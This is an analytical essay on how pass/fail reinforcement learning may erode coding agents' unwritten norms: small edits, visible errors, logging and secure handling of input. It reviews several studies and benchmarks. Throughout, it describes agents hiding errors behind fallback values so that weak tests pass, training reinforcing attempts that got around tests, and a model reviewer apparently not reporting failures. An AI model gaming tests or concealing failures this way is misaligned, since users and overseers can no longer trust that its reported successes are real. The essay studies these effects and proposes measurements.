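However, the penalty may matter less in practice than in the formula. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. If so, the length of training matters as much as the value of β, and a short run without a penalty could do less damage than a long run with a weak one.

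### Why a model may stay close anyway

There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model surprisingly little even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used reinforcement learning with only a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty to train a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For comparison, they trained copies of the models to imitate correct answers from other sources. At equal performance on the new task, the imitating models had lost much of their earlier ability, while the models trained by reinforcement learning scored nearly the same as before on unrelated benchmarks, one of which tests programming.

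They attribute this to reinforcement learning being on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own attempts. Training can reinforce only what the model already writes fairly often, so the model moves to a nearby solution, whereas imitation can pull it towards distant ones. To check this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods. Two learned from the model's own attempts and two from outside examples, and one method in each pair also pushed the model away from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own attempts kept it closer to the starting model, while learning from wrong answers made little difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also concludes that on-policy data, rather than the KL penalty, explains the low rate of forgetting.

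Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a pass/fail reward, this kind of training converges to the model closest to the starting model in KL divergence among reachable models that always pass. If the filtered model is reachable, training converges to it without a KL penalty.

The takeover example does not contradict the theorem, because it does not meet the theorem's conditions. At least one reachable model must pass every time, but in the example none passes more than 40% of the time. The reachable models must also form an exponential family, which neural networks in general do not. The proof treats each update as two steps. The tests filter the model's attempts, and training then adjusts the model to make the passing attempts more likely. Filtering exactly preserves the proportions among passing attempts, but a habit spreads during the adjustment, because making one solution more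 likely in a network usually makes similar solutions to other tasks more likely too.

The experiments also don't rule out erosion, because they measured whether a model could still do other tasks, not whether it still chose the better of two passing solutions. A model that has begun to swallow errors might score as well as before on a programming benchmark. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models, and they did not study methods that learn from slightly outdated attempts. Still, their results are evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning overwrites everything the reward leaves out, and they make it more likely that erosion is selective.

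### Side effects of the training algorithm

Real training algorithms take shortcuts that can favour some passing solutions over others, so they depart from the perfect search for the best score assumed so far. The best-documented case is GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples a group of attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so attempts above the average get a positive number and those below it get a negative one. GRPO then divides this number evenly among the attempt's tokens.

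Liu and colleagues show that the last step introduces a length bias. A failing attempt of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a 100-token failure does, so training discourages long failures less than short ones. Among passing attempts, short ones get more reward per token, which favours brevity. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same split, with training only on correct answers favouring short ones and training only on incorrect answers favouring long ones. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method with the same bias gave longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used correct answers alone.

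Kadam suggests this bias may contribute to overlong code, but among passing attempts it favours small patches. It could still enlarge patches indirectly, if a model that learns to write at length when it is failing also does so when it succeeds.

Liu and colleagues corrected the bias by removing the divisions by length and by standard deviation, and the model's incorrect answers became much shorter with no loss of accuracy. They also inspected five public implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, and found the same length bias in all of them, although PPO's published formula doesn't have it. *λ-GRPO* (2025) reviews this correction and another that weights every token equally, and concludes that they only partly solve the problem. Shenfeld and colleagues used the corrected version for their language models, so their reassuring results don't show what the biased version would do.

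Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always passes or almost always fails, which may matter more for norms. Suppose that one attempt out of 64 passes. Without the division, it gets a score of 0.98, about twice the 0.5 that a passing attempt gets when half the group passes. With the division, the scores are 7.9 and 1. A lone success on a very hard task may reflect a real insight, but it may also have passed by getting around the tests. In that case, the algorithm reinforces the workaround about eight times as strongly as an ordinary success.

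### When keeping a norm takes effort

A norm can also erode because following it uses resources that the agent needs to pass the tests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this problem in a general model where a person values several attributes of the world, but a machine improves only those included in its objective. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. They prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could still reduce one to improve an attribute in its objective.

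An unmentioned attribute can reach its lowest value without causing a disaster. For the person to end up arbitrarily badly off, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, and that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. This typically holds when each attribute has diminishing returns. In their example, a recommendation system optimizes advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but not the diversity of content or the well-being of the community. Overall value rises at first, because the early gains require little sacrifice, and then falls below where it started.

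Coding agents work under limits too, such as a maximum time or number of tokens. Searching a project for an existing helper function and checking which other files call the function under repair both use part of that budget, so an agent that skips them has more left for getting the tests to pass. Following many other norms doesn't use extra budget, though. Fetching all the prices in one query takes no more tokens than fetching them one at a time, and a one-line fix takes fewer than a rewrite.

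A pass/fail reward also violates the theorem's condition that more of a mentioned attribute always scores higher. Once the tests pass, the reward can't rise, so an agent with budget left loses nothing by looking for the helper. The pressure to skip such work should therefore be greatest on tasks the agent can barely finish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm disappears if the machine keeps the unmentioned attributes at their original levels, which is roughly what a KL penalty does for a model's habits.

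### Three predictions

If this account is right, what training does to a norm depends mainly on how often the starting model's solutions pass when they follow the norm, compared with when they break it. Researchers can measure this before training begins.

**Norms unrelated to passing should drift little.** If solutions that follow a norm pass as often as solutions that don't, selecting for passing doesn't favor either kind. For example, tests that use only a few items may pass equally often whether the code makes one query for all the items or a separate query for each. Chance can still change how often a norm is followed. If a model copied the mix among 1,000 passing attempts in each round, a norm that 80% of them followed would typically shift by about one percentage point per round and by about 12 points over 100 rounds. Without a penalty, nothing corrects these shifts, so a very long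 run could weaken a norm that never affected the reward.

**Training should strengthen norms that help code pass tests.** A rewrite is more likely than a one-line fix to break something that already worked. If the tests cover existing behaviour thoroughly, training should make small changes more common. If they cover little of it, a rewrite is nearly as likely to pass, and training should have little effect on the size of a model's changes. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, rewarding only correctness produced edits that worked but were bulky.

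**Norms that hinder passing should erode.** The clearest case is keeping errors visible, since a substitute value sometimes passes a test that a crash would usually fail. Norms that take effort should also erode when the agent is short of time or tokens. Erosion should be worst with hard tasks, weak tests, long training and a small or absent KL penalty. If a model trained under all these conditions still reported its errors as often as the starting model did, that would be strong evidence against erosion.

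## Do agents keep their changes small?

Keeping changes small is the easiest of these norms to measure. Researchers can insert a bug into a working function, so that restoring the original code is a known small repair, and then count how much more a model changes. Several groups did this in 2026, and one also compared the same models before and after training on correctness alone, which directly tests whether such training erodes the norm.

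### Measuring unnecessary edits

Zhu and colleagues inserted one or two bugs into each of the reference solutions to 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with solutions and tests. A typical bug turns `<` into `<=`, shifts the end of a range by one, or reverses a sort. The functions average about ten lines, and half of the tasks require changing only one token.

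Each model received a description of what the function should do, the buggy code, and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The main measure of its repair is the excess edit distance:

```
excess = d(model's repair, buggy code) − d(known repair, buggy code)
```

Here d is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the code. Suppose a buggy function has 100 tokens and contains a `<` that should be `<=`. The known repair replaces one token, so its distance is 0.01. If a model makes this repair and also renames a variable that appears 20 times, it replaces 21 tokens, so its distance is 0.21 and its excess is 0.20. The averages include only repairs that pass the tests.

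Zhu and colleagues also report added cognitive complexity, because a renamed variable adds reading work but no new logic. This score rises with each extra loop or branch, and rises more when one is nested inside another.

To test whether the measures match what programmers care about, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing patches for the same bugs. In pairs with a clear majority, the developers found the patch with the lower excess distance easier to review 95% of the time and more faithful to the original 97% of the time. Added complexity matched their judgments only about 70% of the time. The developers were acquaintances of the researchers but didn't know which model had written each patch. In a separate audit of 100 passing repairs with high excess, one annotator judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes, and four were unclear.

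### Which models over-edit

Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average excess was 0.195, about the same as in the renaming example. The models differed widely, as these results with reasoning switched on show:

| Model | Excess, plain request | Pass rate | Excess, asked to preserve code | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.060 | 91% | 0.033 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 91% | 0.059 | 93% |
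| Grok 4.3 | 0.097 | 86% | 0.048 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.145 | 86% | 0.077 | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.265 | 76% | 0.218 | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 82% | 0.159 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 0.438 | 71% | 0.228 | 79% |

GPT-5.5 made about four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7. The models that edited least also tended to pass most often, so getting the answer right did not require large rewrites.

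More reasoning did not consistently reduce over-editing. Zhu and colleagues ran 19 models both with high reasoning and with little or none. With more reasoning, 11 over-edited less and eight over-edited more. Larger models weren't reliably better either. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, pass rates rose with size, but excess distance did not fall steadily.

Successive models from the same company mostly improved. With reasoning on, the excess fell from 0.438 for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 0.299 for GPT-5.5, and from 0.187 for Z.ai's GLM-4.5 to 0.100 for GLM-5.1. DeepSeek's models did not improve. Developers have probably used more reinforcement learning with each generation, so if it always enlarged edits, the excess should have risen in most of these cases. But companies change many things between models, and some may reward small edits directly.

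### What the extra code does

Zhu and colleagues collected 530 passing repairs with an excess above 0.5 from five leading models and had GPT-5.5 label the unnecessary changes. A repair could have several labels. The model added defensive code, such as broad validation, extra checks or fallbacks, in 64.2% of the repairs and solved the task again from scratch in 63.2%. It changed the function's outputs or side effects in 34.7% and added features such as plot decorations in 23.6%. GPT-5.5 had written 213 of these repairs itself. Without them, the share with defensive code falls to 53%, and solving the task again becomes the most common fault.

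In one case, a function wrongly rejected numeric strings, and the repair was to correct one condition. GPT-5.5 also added code to parse JSON, handle lists and single values, check for infinite numbers and relabel the plot. In another case, a function recorded processor use with one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed a bug in it but also changed the output to a single JSON array. The tests passed, but a program that reads the file line by line would stop working.

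### What one added clause does

In a second run, Zhu and colleagues added the words "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. Average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, added complexity fell by about a quarter, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. The pass rate rose most for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, run without reasoning, from 77% to 87%. For Qwen3-14B, a limit of three changed lines reduced the excess from 0.123 to 0.024 without lowering the pass rate.

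These models can therefore make smaller repairs than they do by default. They have inherited the norm in the sense that they can follow it when reminded, but without a reminder they follow it only partly. The wording of the plain request may explain some of this, since a model told to "complete" a function might reasonably add to it. But both versions of the request use that word, and Claude Opus 4.6 added very little in either case.

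### Training on correctness alone

Testing finished products can't show whether pass/fail training caused the problem, so Zhu and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to repair bugs. When the reward was for correctness only, the model ended with excess editing of 0.189 and a pass rate of 73.5%. When the reward also penalised excess editing, it ended at 0.050 and 78.2%. So the pass/fail reward didn't teach the model to make small edits, even though the version that made smaller edits passed more often.

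This does not show that the training made the edits larger, because the researchers give no score for the untrained model on the same test. Their nearest figure is 0.089, from a separate test with exactly one bug per program. Scores on that test were generally lower. For example, a model trained with the edit penalty scored 0.024 there and 0.050 on the main test. The gap between 0.089 and 0.189 may therefore come from the difference in tasks.

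Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, made the missing comparison. They used two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with three and seven billion parameters, and two languages, Python and Verilog (which engineers use to describe digital circuits). Each model first inserted bugs into correct programs and then learned to repair them through GRPO with a reward for correctness only. The prompt did not ask for small changes. Ke and colleagues count a repair as minimal if it passes the tests and changes no more lines than the reference repair, ignoring comments and formatting. The last column below divides the minimal repairs by all the passing ones:

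| Model and language | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass and are minimal | Minimal share of passing repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | 86.3% → 89.8% | 60.7% → 47.4% | 70% → 53% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% → 68.4% | 36.7% → 8.5% | 64% → 12% |
| 3B, Python | 53.8% → 80.5% | 33.7% → 34.3% | 63% → 43% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% → 47.9% | 34.1% → 18.6% | 74% → 39% |

These results show erosion. In all four cases, the pass rate rose while the share of passing repairs that were minimal fell. In three of them, minimal passing repairs also became less common among all attempts. Training that only filtered out failing patches could not cause this, because it would leave every passing patch at least as likely as before. In those three cases, training must have moved probability from small passing repairs to large ones.

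Given ten attempts at each Verilog bug, the 7B model found a minimal repair for 54% of the bugs before training and 10% afterwards. After training, a user who sampled several repairs and kept the smallest would rarely have ended up with a minimal one.

The habit of rewriting also carried over to a language outside the training. After one model learned to repair only Python, its rate of minimal repairs in Verilog fell from 36.4% to 10.9%, and its Verilog pass rate fell from 57.1% to 48.8%. Rewriting was not helping it pass Verilog tests, so the habit must have come from the Python training. The earlier calculation about swallowed errors relied on the same kind of carryover.

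In theory, such training should have left the size of changes roughly the same or reduced it. The most likely explanation for the damage is that rewriting gave these models an advantage early in training. The prompt describes the whole problem, so a model that can't find the bug can still write a new solution. The Python training tasks came from LeetCode, a site of programming puzzles with many published solutions, which may have made rewriting even easier. Ke and colleagues don't report how often small and large repairs passed before training, so this explanation is a guess. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, too low to do much to prevent the damage.

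Rewriting can also discard correct work. In one of the paper's examples, a function should round numbers ending in .5 away from zero but rounds them towards zero. Swapping two calls, one that rounds up and one that rounds down, fixes this. The model trained on correctness instead replaced the whole function with a shorter one, which handles 14.5 correctly but rounds −14.5 to −14.

### Rewarding small edits

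Ke and colleagues reversed the decline in minimal repairs by adding a small penalty for large ones. A correct repair still earned a reward of 1, but in Python they subtracted up to 0.05 if it was large compared with the other correct attempts at the same bug. They applied the penalty only when at least 80% of the attempts were correct. The 7B model's share of minimal repairs in Python rose from 60.7% before any training to 81.6%, and its pass rate was slightly higher than with the correctness reward alone.

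A penalty this small can work because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. If every attempt passes, a pass/fail reward gives them all the same score and the model learns nothing from them. With the penalty, their scores differ only by the size of the change, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the training signal from even tiny differences as strong as it would be from large ones.

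Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with other ways of teaching the same norm. Their reward for a passing repair was 0.1 minus its excess, and a failed repair got −0.2, so a correct repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. They tested each method on kinds of bug that were absent from training:

| Training method | Pass rate | Excess | Change on a general coding benchmark |
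|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the known repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Imitate the model's own smallest passing repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Learn to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning with the edit penalty | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The model that imitated known repairs had passed 93% of the time on familiar kinds of bug. It seems to have learned to undo those particular bugs, not to make small repairs in general. The reinforcement-learning result fits the evidence that a model stays close to its starting point when it learns from its own attempts. Reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen the norm of keeping changes small, depending on the reward.

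Training with the edit penalty also helped on real bugs in another language. On Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects, it cut the 4B model's excess from 0.114 to 0.060. The model's pass rate stayed near 7%, so the excess figures are averages over few repairs.

### Editing another model's code

Some over-editing may come from a model's preference for its own style. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) had five models, four of them open, write their own versions of functions from Rust projects, and then had every model make the same requested change to every version. It compared each open model's edits to its own code with its edits to each of the other four models' code. In 14 of these 16 comparisons, the model changed its own code less, and seven of those differences were statistically significant. In one case, Olmo3 7B renamed `tmp_dir` to `td` in a function that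 Qwen3.5 had written, without being asked.

The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no such pattern. The comparison is also imperfect because each model wrote only the functions it could get to work, so the sets of tasks differ. Still, the result suggests how pretraining could work against the norm as well as for it. A model that has learned which code is most likely may revise code it would be unlikely to write. Human code is also unlikely in this sense, but Zhong and colleagues did not measure how much the models changed the developers' own versions.

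They also found that telling Olmo3 7B to change only what was necessary did not reliably help. Among tasks it solved both with and without this instruction, the instruction made its edits smaller on code from only one of the five authors. Olmo3 7B is a weak model that solved 12% to 24% of the tasks without the instruction, so the result doesn't contradict the improvement Zhu and colleagues saw in much stronger models.

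Training with a reward for small edits roughly halved the size of Olmo3's edits, and the model passed more tests on code by every author except Olmo3 itself. But it also returned about 20% of the functions unchanged and sometimes skipped a rename that the task required. This is partly because the reward multiplies a score for passing tests by a score for similarity to the old code. An unchanged function can earn up to 0.6 if it still compiles and passes the old tests. A correct edit earns 0.75 if it is as large as the developer's and 0.6 if it is about twice as large, where size is the number of changed characters times the number of changed lines. A model that is unsure of getting the change right may therefore earn more by leaving the code unchanged.

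### When a larger change is better

Some programmers would defend a model that rewrites more than it has to. In the forum discussion *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*, one commenter recalls the common advice to refactor as you go, meaning to tidy code while working on it. The commenter says that people seldom followed this advice, and that programmers are noticing its drawbacks now that models do. A one-line change can hide a bug without fixing it, and a developer who understands the design may be right to replace the whole function.

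That defence doesn't fit these experiments well. Zhu and colleagues started from working reference solutions, so the code around the bug usually needed no repair, and many of the largest edits changed what the function did. A large edit can also make the repair fail. *PAFT* (2026), another study of over-editing, describes a loop over command-line options that stopped too early because it used `break` instead of `continue`. Changing that one word would have fixed it, but one model rewrote the condition and moved other statements, and its patch failed the tests.

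Even when code needs tidying, it helps to do it separately. In *Free Idea*, the programmer Kent Beck includes separating changes to structure from changes to behaviour among the techniques he wants agents to use, and complains that they are "astonishingly bad at safe sequencing". If the tidying is a separate change, a reviewer can check that it leaves behaviour the same, then read the one-line fix on its own. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' study compared the patches only on ease of review and faithfulness. Nobody asked them which version they would rather maintain in a year's time, and they might sometimes have chosen a larger rewrite.

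### From short functions to whole projects

In all of these experiments, models edit single functions, mostly short ones and mostly with artificial bugs. Szalontai, Szauter and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, warn that common bug-fixing benchmarks are small, contain many similar programs and don't fully reflect real practice. The training results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the evidence of erosion comes from two models with at most seven billion.

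The format probably encourages rewriting too. A model that has to return the whole function must write every line again, so changing a line takes no extra work. A coding agent in a large project usually sends only the lines it wants to replace, and a careless rewrite there can break other files and fail their tests. Ke and colleagues note that models typically work this way on whole files and projects, which favours small edits. Goel and colleagues' finding that agents leave about as little unneeded code as developers, when the tests determine what is needed, is consistent with this. A user in the forum discussion also reported not having seen over-editing in Claude Code or Codex "in quite a while", although one person's impression is weak evidence.

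Pass/fail training can therefore cause small models that repair isolated functions to stop keeping their edits minimal, but it may have much less of this effect on agents that train on whole projects with thorough tests. To find out, researchers would need to repeat Ke and colleagues' comparison with an agent that edits files in place, and measure the size of its edits before and after training.

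## Do agents handle errors and untrusted input safely?

In theory, pass/fail training should damage the norm of keeping errors visible more than the norm of small edits, because hiding an error can turn a failed test into a passed one. But there is less direct evidence about error handling. Ke and colleagues measured the size of a model's edits before and after training, whereas the studies of error handling compare finished agents with people. Researchers have measured security more thoroughly than error handling. The two norms are related because secure code has to handle input that ordinary tests never supply.

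### How a swallowed error passes a test

When a program can't carry out an operation, it usually raises an exception. This signal stops the current function and travels up through the functions that called it until some code catches it. If nothing catches it, the program crashes. Code "swallows" an exception if it catches it and continues as if no error had occurred.

Suppose an agent writes the shop's price lookup and misspells the name of a database table, so every query raises an exception. One version of the function lets the exception through. Another catches it and returns 0. Which version passes depends on what the test checks:

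| What the test checks | Exception gets through | Function returns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The checkout page loads | Fail | Pass |
| The price is a whole number | Fail | Pass |
| Tea and jam cost 700 cents | Fail | Fail |
| A database error reaches the caller | Pass | Fail |

When tests check only that a page loads or that a result is a whole number, code that hides the agent's own mistake can pass where code that exposes it would fail. Some real projects have tests this loose, such as the libtiff scripts that GenProg's patches had to pass. Code that hides a database error would fail a test that requires the error to reach the caller.

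A crash can also make an attempt fail more than the check where it occurs. If a script runs ten checks in order and the reward is the share that pass, a crash on the second check loses the remaining eight as well, whereas swallowing the exception might lose only the second.

### When catching an error is right

Good programmers catch exceptions all the time. A program can retry a dropped connection, or close a file before it stops. A web server normally catches any exception that a single request causes, records it and continues to serve other visitors. In the shop, the lookup could catch the database's error and raise one that the checkout page knows how to display:

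```python
    try:
        prices = db.get_prices(items)
    except DatabaseError as error:
        raise PriceUnavailable(items) from error
```

The caller still learns that the lookup failed, and the original error stays attached for whoever investigates. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) calls this property failure truthfulness, which means that a system's outputs accurately represent whether it succeeded or failed internally. A fallback can also be truthful. For example, if the database is down, the shop could show yesterday's price with a warning that it may have changed.

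Zhu and colleagues found that defensive code was the most common kind of unnecessary change in heavily over-edited repairs. Such extra checks do not necessarily hide errors. A check that raises an error on bad input makes a failure more visible, though it may still clutter the code.

### What programmers have noticed

After complaining that models fear exceptions, Karpathy posted a parody function for dividing two numbers, which reports that the division succeeded "without known trauma". Many programmers who replied recognised the habit. One wrote that recent models even catch unexpected values and insert fake ones so that a function can never fail. Another was pleased with Claude Sonnet 4.5 after "the bonanza of swallowed exceptions" in earlier versions.

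Other programmers describe similar habits, such as giving a default value to a dictionary entry that should never be missing. They often blame reinforcement learning, which they say penalises crashes and failed tests. The explanation is plausible, and the earlier calculation shows how quickly such a habit could spread. But these programmers did not count how often models swallow errors, compare that rate with human programmers', or look at the models before reinforcement learning.

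### An audit of agent and human files

Parris attempted the comparison with people. He built a scanner that examines code without running it and looks for 13 kinds of pattern that can conceal a failure, such as a broad catch that discards every exception. He ran it on 955 files from agents' pull requests and 955 files from human ones, matched by programming language and size:

| Measure | Agent files | Human files |
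|---|---|---|
| High-severity findings per file | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| – in JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| – in Python | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| – in TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| Exception-handling failures | 263 | 185 |
| Unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Unclear return values | 30 | 32 |

The agent files had 80% more high-severity findings per file than the human files and 42% more exception-handling failures. The human files did worse on background tasks, where a program starts a job without checking whether it fails. The two were about equal on fallbacks and on return values that don't clearly distinguish "nothing found" from "something went wrong". The audit supports the complaint that agents swallow exceptions, but offers little support for the claim that they invent substitute values more often than people do.

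The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. Parris formed his hypothesis while working with AI-assisted business software, then designed the checks to find what it predicted. The scanner assigns severity by rules of thumb, and he acknowledges that some of the patterns are correct in context. It also cannot distinguish lines the agent wrote from lines that were already in a file the agent edited. The matching does not account for what the software does, although a program that uses a network has more reason to catch exceptions than one that does arithmetic.

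When the code was written may also affect the comparison. In a smaller pilot, Parris took the human files from projects with no commits after 2021, so they were older than the agents' files. He collected new human files for the main comparison but gives no dates for them. The pilot also showed that a single file can greatly affect the results, as one TypeScript file contributed 22 of the 32 high-severity findings among the 100 human files in that language.

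In a larger comparison, however, Cotroneo and colleagues found more improper exception handling in human code than in the models' code. The models wrote single functions from short descriptions, while the agents in Parris's sample changed files in working projects. Agents may swallow more exceptions there because more can fail, but the two studies also define bad exception handling differently.

Parris also had a language model, MiniMax M2, review some of the files. In two of them, the scanner reported a total of 15 failed checks and the model reported none. Parris suggests that the model tends to suppress failures when it reviews code, just as it does when it writes it. But false alarms from the scanner would produce the same disagreement, and he doesn't report that a person checked which was right.

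### Finding the cause

Parris hypothesises that training on human ratings favours code that appears to work, because raters penalise a crash more heavily than a wrong or incomplete result. Pass/fail tests, which he does not single out, could have the same effect. So could pretraining, if the model learned from tutorials and quick scripts that catch every exception. All three explanations fit the audit equally well.

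Parris proposes comparing a model before and after training on human ratings. This would test his own hypothesis, but researchers would need more than two versions of the model to separate it from the others. They could take one starting model and train three copies on the same tasks:

- one copy with human ratings as the reward
- one copy with ordinary tests
- one copy with tests that also make the database, network or files fail and require the error to stay visible.

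They could then give the starting model and all three copies a new set of tasks, make the same kinds of operation fail, and count how many of the otherwise correct programs hide the failure. A high rate in the starting model would suggest that the habit comes from pretraining. A rise only in the copy trained on ratings would support Parris. If the rate rose in the copy trained with ordinary tests but not in the one trained with tests that simulate failures, the gaps in the tests would be the likely cause, and the remedy would be better tests.

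Counting only correct programs matters because training also changes how often the code works. If incorrect programs were included, a model that had only stopped making other mistakes could seem to have changed its error handling.

### Whether agents leave a record

A program that catches an error can record it in a log, a file of messages that engineers read when something goes wrong. Tests seldom check these messages, so logging is another tacit norm. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 agent pull requests with 3,276 human ones from the same 81 projects.

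The study found no sign that agents had abandoned the norm. In 45 of the 77 projects with any logging changes, agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did, but the typical difference was only about 16%. In 58% of projects, agents and people placed a similar share of their log messages in error-handling code. The clearest differences were that people more often wrote messages about normal operation, such as a note that a job has finished, and messages inside loops.

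The study reports that agents failed to follow explicit logging requests 67% of the time. This figure appears to rest on 15 pull requests whose task descriptions mentioned logging, five of which complied. For another 36 pull requests, the project's standing instructions for agents asked for log messages, and only three complied, though some agents may never have received those instructions. Ten more pull requests came from a project that told agents to remove debugging messages before finishing. All ten complied, but the agents may not have added any.

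These samples are small and come from older agents, which ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They suggest that those agents often ignored requests about logging, but the 67% is a poor estimate of how often current agents would ignore them.

Ouatiti and colleagues also describe people as "silent janitors" who clean up agents' logging, because people made 72.5% of the later changes to it. But logging was revised at least as often when people introduced it. Later commits changed it in 82% of the human pull requests that added logging and 77% of the agent ones.

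### Testing code with attacks

Security depends on how a program treats untrusted input, meaning data from someone who may be hostile. A function that unpacks uploaded archives can handle every ordinary archive correctly and still let a specially made one overwrite files elsewhere on the server. Functional tests rarely include such an archive, so the safe and unsafe versions usually both pass. If so, training on pass/fail results should do little to improve or worsen the security habits the model learned from human code.

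To measure this norm, researchers give an agent an ordinary request that doesn't describe the danger, then run one set of tests for function and another for security. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark of this kind called SusVibes. "Vibe coding" means describing software to an agent and accepting its code with little review. They made each of the 186 tasks from the history of a real Python project:

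1. They found a commit, or saved change, in which developers had fixed a security hole and added tests for it.
2. They went back to the version before the fix and removed the whole feature that contained the hole.
3. They had a model write a request for the missing feature that described what it should do, without mentioning the hole.
4. They checked that the old insecure version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and that the fixed version passed both.

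In the original experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 with an agent program called SWE-agent wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions were insecure. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest secure rate, at 12.9%.

One task asked for a password-checking function in Django, a popular web framework. Some accounts have no usable password, and the secure version does a dummy calculation for them so that the reply takes about as long as usual. Claude Sonnet 4's version returned immediately for these accounts, so an attacker could time the replies and learn which usernames exist. A programmer who valued efficiency and didn't know about this attack might well remove the dummy calculation as waste.

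These results don't show that agents are worse than people. Zhao and colleagues chose features that human developers had first written insecurely, so the original human code fails the security tests on every task, and an agent that is secure on 11.8% of tasks does better. A fair comparison would have other programmers attempt the same requests. They might miss many of the same dangers, as participants in password-storage studies have.

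### How far newer models have improved

Kadam tested current models on SusVibes in his 2026 re-evaluation. Each frontier model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests, so on about four tasks in ten its code worked but was insecure. The share of working solutions that are insecure depends on how many tasks an agent solves. With a 40-point gap, it is four-fifths if the agent solves half of the tasks, but less than half if it solves 90%. Across the models, the ability to complete long programming tasks had a correlation of 0.97 with the rate of secure solutions.

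BaxBench is an easier test in some respects. A model builds the server side of a web application from a specification, and the benchmark then runs attacks against the running program. *BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks based on 28 scenarios, such as a small online service, each in several web frameworks. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that the tasks cover six programming languages and 13 types of weakness. According to Kadam, attacks in the original experiments succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs.

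In Kadam's own tests, the strongest closed models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, wrote correct and secure programs for 56% to 59% of BaxBench tasks. Leading open models managed 40% to 52%, and smaller ones 26% to 33%. Security thus improves with general ability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that modern training steadily destroys it. But as with the size of edits, comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of pass/fail rewards.

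A newer model can also write less secure code than its predecessor. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many SusVibes tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the tasks that all four tested models solved, 21% of its solutions were secure, compared with 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged over three agent programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer than 40 tasks with each program, so this comparison covers few tasks.

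### The defences that agents leave out

Two other benchmarks give similar overall results. The best agent on *SecureVibeBench* (2026) wrote correct and secure code for 23.8% of its 105 C and C++ tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer agents on 450 tasks in seven languages. The agents wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was also secure for only 25.1%.

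Wu and colleagues' results also show which security norms agents follow without a reminder. These are the shares of attempts, over all six agents, that were both working and secure:

| Type of weakness | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer | 34.3% |
| Unsafe file paths | 24.3% |
| Injection, where input runs as a command | 23.9% |
| Missing access control | 18.3% |
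| Requests to addresses an attacker chooses | 2.4% |
| Exposure of private information | 0.7% |

A programmer can often prevent a memory error by adding a check next to the line that needs it, and careful human code contains many such checks. To avoid exposing private information, the programmer has to know which data is private and who will receive the reply. That knowledge often comes from the people who run the service and may not appear in the surrounding code or the request. One would expect this pattern if models learn the visible form of good code better than the reasons behind it.

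A typical failure involved a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi K3 wrote the service, tested it with 33 checks of its own, fixed a bug with corrupt archives and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it didn't guard against malicious files. It read YAML, a common format for settings, using a library's default mode, which can let an uploaded file make the server create objects of the attacker's choice. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed the security tests too.

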